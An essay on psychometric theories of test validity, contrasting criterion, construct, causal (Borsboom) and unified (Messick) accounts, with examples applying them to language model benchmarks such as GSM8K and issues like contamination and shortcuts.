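# The causal theory of test validity and what it asks of language model benchmarks

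## Tests, attributes and the older meanings of validity

In psychology and education, a test is usually called valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A valid spelling test, for example, measures how well people spell. Researchers have argued for about a century over what this requires. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They were writing about psychological tests, but the dispute now also matters for language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. This is because developers compare and describe these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

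A model might solve 90% of a set of arithmetic word problems. In a typical problem, a baker fills six trays with twelve rolls each and sells fifty rolls, and the model has to work out that 22 are left. GSM8K, from 2021, is a widely used set of this kind, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use it as a worked example in *Measuring what Matters*, their review of 445 language model benchmarks. Its makers offered it as a probe of informal reasoning. They also attributed the problems' difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they gave their own model a calculator, since arithmetic slips could lower a score for reasons that have little to do with either. The 90% might therefore reflect skill at multi-step reasoning, reading, multiplying, or some blend of these. It might also reflect an earlier encounter with the same problems, and the score alone is not enough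 to tell which explanation is right.

### The parts of a test

An item is a single question or task in a test, and the respondent is the person or model that answers it. A scoring rule turns the answers into a score, such as the share of problems solved. The attribute is the property that the test's makers want to measure, such as arithmetic skill or extraversion.

A construct is the theoretical concept of an attribute, but writers on testing often use the two words interchangeably. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), for example, defines a construct as a "postulated attribute of people". The difference matters because people can develop a detailed concept of something that doesn't exist. Chemists once did this with phlogiston, a substance they thought burning released.

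A benchmark has all of these parts. Bean and colleagues describe one as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, and their "phenomenon" corresponds to what a psychologist would call the attribute.

| | Intelligence test | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | a person | a language model |
| Item | a vocabulary or reasoning question | a word problem |
| Score | points over all items | share of answers that exactly match the key |
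| Attribute | intelligence | multi-step mathematical reasoning |

In both columns the items are a sample from a much larger set that the makers could have used, and how they choose the sample limits what anyone can infer from the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that takes its questions from a competition that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score on those questions is a poor guide to how it would do with awkward ones. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% drew their items only from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.

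Latent variable is a term from statistics for an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain why item answers vary together, such as why respondents who solve one word problem tend to solve others. Suppose that half of all respondents are strong, with a 0.9 chance of solving any given item, and half are weak, with a 0.3 chance. Within each group, success on one item carries no information about success on the next. Across all respondents, each item has a success rate of 0.6, so if two items were unrelated, 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of respondents would solve both. The actual figure is 45%, the average of 81% for strong respondents and 9% for weak ones. The two items therefore have a correlation of about .38, which is due entirely to the split between strong and weak respondents.

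Working models usually replace the two groups with a continuous scale, written θ. They keep the same two assumptions: the chance of a right answer rises with θ, and among respondents with the same θ the answers are independent of one another, so that

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | θ) = P(X₁ | θ) × … × P(Xₙ | θ),

where Xᵢ is the answer to item i. The latent variable is the model's representative for the construct, as Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, his doctoral dissertation, puts it. A good statistical fit still leaves open which attribute θ represents, if it represents any. With benchmarks the respondents are models, so an analysis of this kind needs scores from a good many of them. Some researchers have begun to try it, using factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few latent variables behind a large table of correlations.

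Some terms apply mainly to language models. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Memorisation is answering an item by recalling a stored answer to it or to a close copy. Contamination makes memorisation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Models have done significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues regard this as a likely sign of contamination. A shortcut is a cue or rule that gives right answers on the test without the process that people take the score to show, such as adding up every number in a problem that contains the word "altogether".

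### Kelley's definition

In 1927 the American psychologist Truman Kelley wrote that the problem of validity is "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (Shaw and Crisp, 2011) quotes the line, and various textbooks still repeat the idea, according to *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013).

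On this definition, validity belongs to the test and depends on what its makers claim for it. A test can therefore be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Bean and colleagues, for example, judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general. The items and the 90% score are the same in both cases.

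A vague claim is hard to check. Of the benchmark papers in the review, 78.2% define the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested, and only 53.4% of the papers offer any evidence that the benchmark measures it.

Kelley's sentence does not explain what "measures" means. Much of the later theory of validity consists of attempts to explain it or to avoid the term.

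### Criterion validity

In the first half of the twentieth century, validity was usually explained as the correlation between a test and a criterion. A criterion is an outcome or another measure that the tester already cares about or trusts. The tester gives the test to a group of people, obtains the criterion for the same people, and correlates the two. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in one variable that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. An admissions test that correlates .5 with later grades thus accounts for a quarter of the variance in grades.

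Walter Bingham defined validity along these lines in 1937, as the correlation of test scores with some other objective measure of what the test is used to measure. J. P. Guilford went further in 1946, holding, as Shaw and Crisp report, that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". Later writers called the validity predictive when the criterion comes after the test, as grades do, and concurrent when the tester collects both at about the same time. A tester might do the latter to find out whether a multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation.

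The approach is attractive because it requires no theory of what goes on in the respondent. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, if word-problem scores correlate strongly, across models, with the share of invoices the models later handle correctly, a firm choosing a model to check invoices has a good reason to look at the scores, whatever produces them.

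The method needs a criterion more trustworthy than the test, and for many attributes there is none. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who counts the dots in a patient's copy of a figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks the count against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has called one easy-going patient rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening blotters may be no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots, and it is arbitrary to call one the test and the other the standard.

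Psychologists can come to trust a test over the criterion they first used to judge it. They first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for whatever had distorted the teachers' view. Cronbach and Meehl compare this with the thermometer, whose readings at first roughly matched people's sense of hot and cold and were later used to correct it. They thought the process legitimate, but a simple correlation with a criterion cannot explain why psychologists should ever trust the test over the criterion.

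### Construct validity and the nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl had served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test publishers ought to investigate. The committee kept criterion validity and also recognised content validity, which a tester establishes by defining a universe of items and sampling systematically from it. It introduced the term construct validity for attributes such as anxiety, where testers accept neither a criterion nor a universe of items as an adequate definition.

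Their 1955 article explains how anyone could validate a test under those conditions. They viewed a theory as an interlocking system of laws, which they called a nomological network. A law may be strict or statistical, and it may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with each other. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in this network, so defining anxiety means stating the laws in which it occurs. To validate a test of anxiety, a researcher adds to the network the proposition that the test measures anxiety, derives predictions about correlations, and checks whether they hold.

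Borsboom gives the example of a theory with three constructs: intelligence, general knowledge and criminal behaviour. The theory links intelligence positively to general knowledge and negatively to criminal behaviour. The observable quantities are IQ scores, scores on a general knowledge test, and months spent in prison. If the IQ test measures intelligence and the other two quantities track their constructs, IQ scores should correlate positively with knowledge scores and negatively with months in prison. Suppose a researcher finds correlations of .5 and −.4. Both have the predicted sign, so the observed relations fit the theoretical ones. On Borsboom's reading of Cronbach and Meehl, construct validity consists in this fit.

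The theory in the example predicts only signs, so correlations of .2 and −.1 would have fitted it too. It also makes no prediction about the remaining pair, general knowledge and months in prison, whose correlation could mathematically lie anywhere between about −.99 and .59 given the two observed figures. A theory that also predicted this correlation would have one more chance of being wrong, and would be better supported if it turned out right. Cronbach and Meehl argue more generally that many successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour count for more than a few about similar ones.

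If the correlation with months in prison had been +.4, the researcher would have had three possible explanations. The test may not measure intelligence, the theory may be wrong about intelligence and crime, or the study may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl gave no rule for choosing among these, but they insisted that anyone who revises the theory to fit the result must then collect new data.

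The absence of a correlation can be as informative as its presence. In the article's example, an imaginary test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an examination, .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. These correlations fit a test of proneness to anxiety. They might also fit a test of academic ambition, but X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against that interpretation.

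Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validity as a matter of degree, ideally expressed as the proportion of variance in test scores that the construct accounts for. Usually a researcher can only set bounds on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least .40², or 16%, of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, .60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the construct's share. The true figure seems to lie between 36% and 84%.

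They also counted other kinds of evidence, some of which reads like an early account of the trouble with benchmarks. Scores on one reasoning test depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. Coaching raises scores on some mental tests. Following the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, they held that such a test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves pupils' intellectual work in school, but poor validity if it improves only their test-taking. They also recommended watching people work through the items. If students lose marks on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics.

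Researchers do not always follow the full programme. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have used nomological networks to quantify construct validity, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. In Bean and colleagues' review, 35.2% of the benchmark papers compare their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is roughly one part of such a network.

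Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that one validates "a principle for making inferences" and not the test itself, an idea Samuel Messick later built into his view of validity as a judgment about the interpretation and use of scores. They were less clear about whether the attribute has to exist. They asked which constructs "account for variance in test performance", which sounds like a question about causes. Yet a researcher can establish the fit between observed and theoretical correlations without deciding whether intelligence exists, and Borsboom and Hathcoat both think the account works this way. Two early commentators, Harold Bechtoldt and Jane Loevinger, disagreed about the account so thoroughly that, in Borsboom's view, they were discussing different ideas under one name.

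## The causal definition of validity

Borsboom and colleagues set two conditions for a test to be valid: the attribute it measures must exist, and variations in that attribute must "causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes". Truman Kelley had not explained what it takes for a test to measure something, and Cronbach and Meehl had left it unclear whether the thing has to exist. The article's abstract says that a test is valid "if" the two conditions hold, while the sixth chapter of Borsboom's dissertation, which he based on the three authors' manuscript, has "if and only if". The difference matters because the authors use the definition mostly to rule things out, which requires the conditions to be necessary.

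They argue that nobody can measure an attribute that does not exist. If the attribute exists but differences in it do not cause differences in the scores, the test measures something else or nothing at all. In all other cases, the test is valid. Borsboom expected many readers to reply that they tell their students this all the time. He answered that the leading writers on validity of the previous two decades hardly ever put it that way, and that the idea contradicts most of what they wrote.

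### What the two conditions require

The existence condition makes this a realist account. Someone contradicts themselves if they say that a test measures attitudes towards nuclear energy and also that attitudes do not exist.

The attribute need not be a natural phenomenon to meet the condition. Borsboom imagines a rater who compares Donald Duck with Mickey Mouse by counting their aggressive acts in five randomly chosen minutes of film. The characters and their aggression are invented, but the rater still supposes that the two differ in how aggressive they are across all their films, and that this difference explains the difference in the counts. Borsboom considers that enough to meet the condition. Whether intelligence or extraversion meets it is a separate dispute.

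The causal condition is about differences between respondents. Borsboom claims that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores, which he regards as not very controversial. He does not make the much stronger claim that John's intelligence caused John to score 112, because he treats intelligence as a dimension on which people differ and thinks it meaningless or false to speak of it as a cause at work inside one person. His claim allows for other causes of score differences, such as a bad night's sleep. It requires only that if respondents differ in the attribute, their scores will differ as a result, so a test can still be valid when respondents are all alike.

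Some familiar "measures" fail because the causation runs the wrong way. Researchers often compute socioeconomic status as a weighted sum of income, education and quality of neighbourhood. A pay rise increases the sum rather than resulting from it. Borsboom calls this indexing, and thinks the choice of components is a matter of convention and usefulness. One can still ask whether the question "What is your annual income?" is a valid measure of income.

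Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, makes a similar complaint about the Big Five, the five broad traits that many personality psychologists use to describe people. Researchers often derive these traits by principal components analysis, which computes weighted sums that summarise a large set of scores. A weighted sum of scores cannot have caused the scores. To test whether traits cause the scores, a researcher has to fit a model in which they do. Robert McCrae and colleagues fitted such a model in 1996 and, when the data did not support it, blamed the modelling technique.

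### Why correlation is not enough

Measurement runs in one direction, from the attribute to the score. A warmer room makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, but warming the bulb with a hand does not heat the room. Correlation cannot capture this direction because the correlation of X with Y is the same as that of Y with X. Borsboom argues that any account of validity that does not require the attribute to cause the score leads to absurd results. His criticism extends to the many psychologists who, he suspects, have replaced the criterion with the construct but still think of validity as a correlation.

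Guilford held that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. In the social sciences, nearly everything correlates at least slightly with everything else, so on his view nearly every test would be valid, to some degree, for nearly everything. The causal account avoids this absurd result because not everything causes everything else.

Even a perfect correlation does not make a measure valid. Suppose someone records the loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning over many strikes. Both depend on how strong the discharge is and how far away it is, so the readings might correlate perfectly. If validity were correlation, the sound recordings would then be a perfectly valid measure of brightness. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter wrote in 1999 that two perfectly correlated constructs are really one construct under two labels, which would make loudness and brightness the same thing.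 They are different things, although each predicts the other well. On the causal account, the recordings do not measure brightness, because the brightness of the lightning has no effect on the loudness of the thunder.

Valid measurement can also occur without any correlation. Borsboom imagines measuring rods with a metre stick that makes no errors. The readings correlate perfectly with the true lengths when the rods differ in length, but he puts the correlation at zero when they are all the same length. (Strictly, it is undefined, because the formula divides by a spread of zero.) A correlational account then implies that the stick is not valid for measuring the length of these identical rods, even if each is 4.2 feet long and the stick has measured this correctly.

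With an imperfect instrument the same thing happens gradually. If the errors are random and unrelated to length, the correlation between readings and true lengths is

r = σ_L / √(σ_L² + σ_E²),

where σ_L is the standard deviation of the lengths and σ_E that of the errors. Suppose σ_E is 1 cm. Then r is .95 for rods whose lengths have a standard deviation of 3 cm, .71 if it is 1 cm, and .45 if it is half a centimetre. The stick is the same each time. Psychologists have formulas that correct for a restricted range, and Borsboom grants that these remove some of the trouble. They cannot help when the range is zero.

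He also points out that height and weight correlate about .80 in the general population. Weight thus accounts for 64% of the variance in height, but a bathroom scale does not measure height.

The scale example is less clear-cut than the thunder example, because differences in height cause some of the differences in what the scale shows. Taller people weigh more partly because their bodies are larger. Taken literally, the causal condition would make the scale a valid test of height. The example is a good argument against defining validity as correlation, but it also exposes a gap in the causal definition, and critics have since disputed how much of the variation an attribute has to cause.

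### Why a loose theory cannot pick out an attribute

Cronbach and Meehl had themselves found criterion validity inadequate for attributes such as anxiety, so Borsboom needed a different argument against them. He based it on the distinction between meaning and reference. In an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, "the morning star" means the last star visible in the morning, and "the evening star" means the first one visible in the evening. The meanings differ, but both phrases refer to the planet Venus. A nomological network gives the word "intelligence" a meaning, but for Borsboom, validity depends on whether the word refers to a real attribute and whether the test responds to that attribute.

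A network needs a separate account of reference unless its description fits only one attribute. In the small theory from the previous section, intelligence would be whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour. Years of schooling probably fit that description too, and so might parents' income or a habit of reading newspapers.

More laws would shorten the list of candidates, and Borsboom allows that the laws of physics may be strict enough to leave only one. Psychologists have what Borsboom calls "nomological sketchwork", which consists mostly of positive or negative correlations between two things. Even a candidate whose correlations had random signs would satisfy five such laws one time in 32, and attributes that resemble intelligence would do so much more often.

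Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations" and concluded that constructs are vague. They wrote that we will be able to say what anxiety is once we know all the laws about it. Borsboom thinks the problem is worse, because if the description of a construct fits many attributes, a match between predicted and observed correlations cannot show that the test measures the intended one. Taken strictly, Cronbach and Meehl's account also implies that a psychologist without a network of laws could not even suspect that IQ tests measure intelligence, though that suspicion seems reasonable.

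The two views also differ over what happens when a theory changes. Cronbach and Meehl describe a researcher who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all correlate, and infers that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a test with coloured blocks and mimed instructions turns out to correlate with these tests too, and the researcher has to reconsider. They held that altering the network in effect redefines the construct.

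If "intelligence" refers to an attribute that was there all along, the researcher had a false belief about it and now has a better one. Most people would say the same of the discovery that the morning star is a planet. This realist description seems more natural, but it leaves open the hard question of how a word comes to refer to an attribute that nobody has observed except through test scores.

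Borsboom concedes that a realist reading of Cronbach and Meehl comes very close to his own view. They describe a construct as an attribute "assumed to be reflected in test performance". On the realist reading, a match between theory and correlations is useful evidence of validity but does not constitute it, and a bad mismatch is a sign that something has gone wrong.

Borsboom develops the point by asking what rival hypotheses are rivals to. Cronbach and Meehl, and Messick after them, told researchers to rule out rival explanations of their results. These must be rivals to the hypothesis that some attribute produces the differences in scores. An instrumentalist, who judges theories and measurements by their usefulness, would presumably have to rule out rivals to the hypothesis that the test is useful. Borsboom replies that the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, comes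 in a big heavy box that would be very useful for hitting people on the head, which has no bearing on whether the test is valid. An instrumentalist could answer that only some uses count, but if the use that counts is finding out how intelligent people are, validity again depends on the attribute.

### Validity and validation

The definition is about what exists and what it causes, which is a question of ontology. Borsboom thinks most of the literature on validity is instead about epistemology, or how people find out. He therefore separates validity, a property that a test has or lacks, from validation, the research people do to find out whether a test is valid. A test can be valid before anyone has shown that it is, or invalid even though all the evidence so far supports it.

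The measurement theorist Michael Kane holds instead that validity depends on how well the evidence supports the proposed interpretation or use of the scores. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) objects that an interpretation could then have high validity and still be false. Its example is the measurement of phlogiston in the eighteenth century. Taken at face value, Kane's view seems to imply that the interpretations of those measurements were valid, although phlogiston does not exist. On the causal account, the chemists never measured phlogiston, however reasonable it was for them to think they had.

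Borsboom also uses the distinction to explain why psychologists have named so many kinds of validity. He argues that they turned the names of research activities into properties of the test. Asking people what they think of a test became face validity, checking whether it predicts anything interesting became predictive validity, and investigating whether the data fit a theory of the attribute became construct validity. The methods for measuring length, blood pressure and brain size also have little in common. The only assumption he finds behind all of them is that the attribute makes a difference somewhere in the chain of events leading to the reading.

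Borsboom applies the word "valid" to tests themselves, as older usage did. Many theorists say that only an interpretation of scores can be valid, because a test makes no claims. Borsboom agrees that "valid" is an odd word for an instrument, but he invented a test to show why he keeps the older usage. The number test has one item: "write down a number between 70 and 130". He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute, and jokes that his studies strongly support this because the scores do not correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. The interpretation is therefore valid, even though the test plainly is not.

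A theorist might reply that validity only ever concerned interpretations of the form "test X measures attribute Y". Borsboom accepts this, but then an interpretation is valid exactly when it is true, so "valid" means no more than "true".

Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, makes much the same complaint about Borsboom's own definition. He argues that if a valid test is one that measures what it should, the concept of validity adds nothing to the concept of measurement. He also asks why people who use "validity" to mean the strength of an argument don't just say so. The complaint about redundancy seems correct, but it does little to weaken the definition, because the important part is the claim about measurement, which psychologists could accept or reject even if they gave up the word "validity". *Whose consensus is it anyway?* (2012), a comment on an overview by Newton, traces many of the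 field's conceptual problems to the word's two meanings. One of them is the factual claim that a test measures what it purports to measure.

The causal definition does not make validation easier. Borsboom calls the claim that a test is valid one of the more serious claims a scientist can make, and a difficult one to prove or refute. But the definition changes what validation research should look for. Borsboom wants validation to supply a theory of how respondents arrive at their answers, because no table of correlations can replace that knowledge.

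### A valid test and a good test

Borsboom separates whether a test measures an attribute from how well it does so. A correlation can be larger or smaller, but in his view differences in the attribute either produce differences in the scores or they don't, so validity is all or nothing. Cronbach and Meehl, by contrast, treated validity as a matter of degree.

He also doubts that anyone could rank tests by their validity. Suppose intelligence accounts for more of the variance in Wechsler scores than in scores on the Stanford-Binet, another IQ test, but the Wechsler is biased against women and the Stanford-Binet is not. It is unclear which test would be more valid. Comparing an IQ test with an extraversion questionnaire is harder still, and he likens it to asking whether the American baseball team is better at baseball than the Dutch soccer team is at soccer.

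This is a good argument against a single overall grade. It is weaker against the narrower quantity Cronbach and Meehl had in mind, the share of variance due to the attribute, which does come in degrees. As in the rods example, Borsboom objects that this share changes with the group of respondents even when the test stays the same.

If validity is all or nothing, a valid test can still be a bad one, for example because it is imprecise. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that is not random error, and the test's correlation with any other variable cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of .49 can therefore correlate at most .70 with anything else. Psychologists usually regard this as an upper limit on validity, but for Borsboom it limits only prediction. A kitchen scale that is often wrong by 50 grams still measures weight, though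 not well. Asking how precisely a test measures intelligence also makes sense only if the test measures intelligence.

Scores can also depend on several attributes at once. Borsboom's example is a gardener who judges the genetic quality of grass seed by how tall the grass grows. Better seed produces taller grass, so the test is valid. If someone then mows half the lawn, the height also depends on the mower, and Borsboom accepts that the test is also valid for the presence of lawn mowers. Similarly, an IQ test is valid for dyslexia, motivation and reading ability as well as intelligence.

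To single out one attribute, a tester has to keep the others from varying or block their effects. Leaving people with dyslexia out of a study is an example of the first, and telling people that a personality questionnaire has no right or wrong answers is an example of the second. The definition of validity is broad enough that a bathroom scale would be valid for height, since height affects weight. It excludes only tests that do not respond to the attribute at all, so other methods are needed to find out what else a test responds to.

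Bias is a special case of this. In the notation of the previous section, an item is unbiased between groups if

P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ),

so that people with the same level of the attribute have the same chance of a right answer whichever group they belong to. An intelligence test with difficult English words violates this if one group knows less English. It responds to vocabulary as well as intelligence, but that does not show that it fails to respond to intelligence. The formula also contains θ, and Borsboom concludes from this that anyone who calls a test biased is already assuming that it measures something.

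A valid test may also predict badly. Items that measure the same attribute tend to correlate with each other, so each repeats part of the information in the rest. Suppose two items each correlate .4 with how much students talk in group discussions. If the items are uncorrelated, together they account for 32% of the variance in talking. If they correlate .6, they account for only 20%. Someone who only wants to predict will therefore choose items that correlate weakly with each other, and these are likely to measure different attributes.

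Psychologists built the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire, to predict psychiatric diagnoses. Borsboom does not object to such tests and sees no reason why they must first be valid measures of anything. By the same reasoning, a firm that uses word-problem scores to predict which model will check invoices well does not need those scores to be valid measures.

Unbiased measurement can even prevent equal prediction. Suppose an unbiased IQ test has a reliability of .8 in two groups with average scores of 100 and 110. High scores are partly luck, so the best estimate of a person's real level is closer to the group's average than the score is. For a score of 120, the estimate is 100 + .8 × 20 = 116 in the first group and 110 + .8 × 10 = 118 in the second. If job performance depends only on intelligence, the same score predicts slightly better performance in the second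 group.

Roger Millsap published the general result in 1997 that if two groups differ in their average level of the attribute, a test that predicts equally well for both with the same formula must be biased. Borsboom complains that the 1999 US professional standards for testing still gave identical prediction formulas across groups as a broadly accepted definition of an unbiased test.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who selects people by their scores. In the example, an employer who wants every successful applicant to have an estimated level of at least 118 must require a score of 122.5 from the first group and 120 from the second. Many people would find that unfair, but a single cut-off would make the selection less accurate, and using the same prediction formula for both groups would require a biased test. Borsboom regards this as a moral problem. He does not think it makes sense to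 combine accuracy of measurement, predictive value and fairness into one overall validity, because improving one can worsen another.

### An earlier answer

Before Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh settled on the causal definition, they argued in *Validity and Truth* that a test X is valid for an attribute Y if and only if the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. They then asked what would make it true that IQ scores measure intelligence, and concluded that the answer depends on the theory of measurement.

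In fundamental measurement theory, measuring means assigning numbers to people so that the relations among the numbers mirror observed relations among the people. IQ scores don't do this, since two people who get different items right can get the same total. On this theory, the claim that IQ tests measure intelligence is false, and so are similar claims about nearly all psychological tests.

In classical test theory, a person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of a test with no memory of earlier attempts. If intelligence is just the true score on an IQ test, then the test measures intelligence by definition, and every other test is just as valid for its own true score. If intelligence is something outside the test, then the test counts as measuring it as long as true scores rise with it. But true scores also rise with many other attributes, so the test would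 measure those as well.

In its simplest form, latent variable theory requires expected scores to rise with intelligence and to be the same for people of equal intelligence. A test may or may not meet this requirement.

The authors found no logical or empirical argument that forces anyone to choose one of these theories, and concluded that the meaning of validity is partly indeterminate. Whether IQ tests measure intelligence becomes a factual question only after someone has chosen a theory of measurement, and that choice may be a matter of convention or values. "Much to our surprise", they wrote, they agreed with Messick that validity involves values.

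While the paper was still in press, Borsboom wrote in the preface to his dissertation that he no longer agreed with its conclusion. In the fifth chapter, he goes through the same theories again and concludes that they converge. He dismisses classical test theory as having no serious account of measurement. He argues that fundamental measurement theory has to allow for random error and should require only a causal relation instead of experimental control. With those changes, it is almost the same as latent variable theory. He drops latent variable theory's requirement that scores reflect a single attribute, which he finds unrealistic for psychological tests, and keeps only the requirement that an attribute exists and causes variation in the scores.

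This is a good case for understanding "measures" causally, but it depends on the changes Borsboom makes to the other theories. A defender of fundamental measurement can reject those changes, insist on observable relations and experimental control, and still say that IQ tests measure nothing. The choice that *Validity and Truth* described remains, although Borsboom has given reasons for making it one way.

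## Messick's unified validity

Borsboom and his co-authors were arguing against a much broader definition of validity, which the psychologist Samuel Messick set out in a 1989 chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. His definition soon dominated the field. Testers had usually treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate kinds of validity, and could offer one in place of another. Messick thought this fragmented the concept and left out the values and social effects involved in testing.

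Messick defined validity as "an overall evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they base on them. He repeated the definition in a shorter article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). The judgment is unified because it takes into account every kind of evidence about what the scores mean. Content and criterion evidence still count, but as parts of construct validity.

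Messick considered validity a property of the meaning someone gives to test scores, and of any action that follows from it, rather than of the test itself, because scores depend on who takes the test and in what circumstances as well as on the items. He called validation a continuing process because new evidence can change a judgment of validity.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish together, take a similar approach. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. It lists five sources of evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

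### Two threats to validity

Messick thought every test suffers to some extent from two faults. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out something important. A set of word problems that need only addition would underrepresent arithmetic skill. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, which is reliable variation in the scores that comes from something other than the attribute. Because this variation is reliable, adding more items of the same kind does not average it away.

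Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard for some people. Pupils who know the history but read poorly get low scores on a history test written in difficult English. It can also make a test too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, or a musician has practised the piece in a sight-reading test. Both effects occur in benchmarks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which is itself difficult for some models. A model trained on a benchmark's questions has the same advantage as the musician.

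Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on how the construct is defined. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but Messick notes that American mathematics teachers had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes both knowledge and communication. Testers therefore have to justify the boundary they draw around a construct.

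### The six aspects

In the 1995 article, Messick divided validity into six aspects, which he used to check that an argument for an interpretation had not skipped anything important. He did not mean them as six kinds of validity. The table applies the six aspects to a benchmark of arithmetic word problems and matches them to the *Standards*.

| Aspect | What the tester asks | Example | Nearest source in the *Standards* |
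|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole attribute? | Do some problems involve fractions or awkward numbers? | test content |
| Substantive | Do respondents use the processes that the interpretation assumes? | Does the model work through the steps? | response processes |
| Structural | Does the scoring fit the structure of the attribute? | Should success on long problems make up for failure on percentages? | internal structure |
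| Generalizability | Do the scores hold for other items, groups and occasions? | Does the model do as well on reworded problems? | no single source |
| External | Do the scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts? | Do they correlate more with algebra than with trivia? | relations to other variables |
| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use the scores? | Do firms that rely on them choose worse models? | consequences of testing |

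Messick also arranged validity in a two-by-two table, which he called a progressive matrix. It separates interpreting scores from using them, and evidence from consequences. Construct validity appears in all four cells. Using a score requires further evidence that it is relevant and useful for the purpose. For consequences, the tester also examines the values implied by a label such as "intelligence" and the social effects of using the test. Shepard (2016), who defends the broad definition, considers the matrix a mistake because it separates things that belong together. Messick admitted that the cells overlap.

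### Response processes as one strand of evidence

Borsboom wants validation to explain how respondents arrive at their answers, and the substantive aspect of Messick's framework comes close to this. Messick asks for items that cover the domain's topics and also call on the processes that matter in it. He also asks for empirical evidence that respondents use those processes, so an expert's opinion that a problem requires reasoning is not enough.

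Testers can collect this evidence by asking people to think aloud, tracking their eye movements, timing the parts of a task, or studying how the scores on those parts correlate. They can also build a mathematical or computer model of the task. Messick drew here on the psychologist Susan Embretson, who proposed breaking a task into its component processes and combining them into a theory of performance. For a word problem, the processes might be reading the text, choosing the operations and calculating. If that theory is right, an extra operation should make a problem harder, but changing the baker's name should not.

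Messick wrote that direct study of these processes was possibly the most illuminating evidence. Many interpretations depend on it, even when they don't appear to. In 1975 he discussed a spelling test in which a teacher dictates the words. A report that a child failed to spell them describes only an outcome. To report that the child is unable to spell them, the tester has to rule out that the child was deaf, inattentive or unwilling.

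Even so, Messick did not require evidence about processes. He held that validity cannot rest on any single form of evidence, and that any one form can be missing if the rest supports the interpretation and counts against its rivals. A tester who leaves out one of the six aspects has to justify the omission. Someone who doesn't know how people solve the items could therefore still make a case for validity, though in Borsboom's view they would not yet have answered the main question.

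### Where the accounts differ

Messick treats validity as a property of an interpretation or use of test scores, so it comes in degrees, because support for a claim can be stronger or weaker. Borsboom instead treats it as a property of the test that depends on whether the attribute affects the scores, which makes it all or nothing.

Messick, unlike Borsboom, includes social consequences in validity, but more narrowly than his definition suggests. Harm counts against validity if it results from underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. If a test correctly shows that one group reads less well and people respond badly, Messick calls the resulting harm a problem of social policy. However, in his 1989 chapter he made the overall worth of a testing programme, including its side effects, part of validating the test's use.

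Messick and the causal theory also disagree about the role of response processes. For Messick, evidence about these processes supports a judgment of validity that might hold without it. In the causal theory, validity depends on the process that leads from the item to the answer, because the attribute must affect the answer through that process. Other evidence matters only as a clue to whether it does.

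Messick was a realist of sorts. Hathcoat quotes a 1998 passage in which Messick says that constructs are attempts to capture traits that exist independently of them, but that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality. An interpretation based on such a construct could presumably have some validity under Messick's account, though it could have none under Borsboom's.

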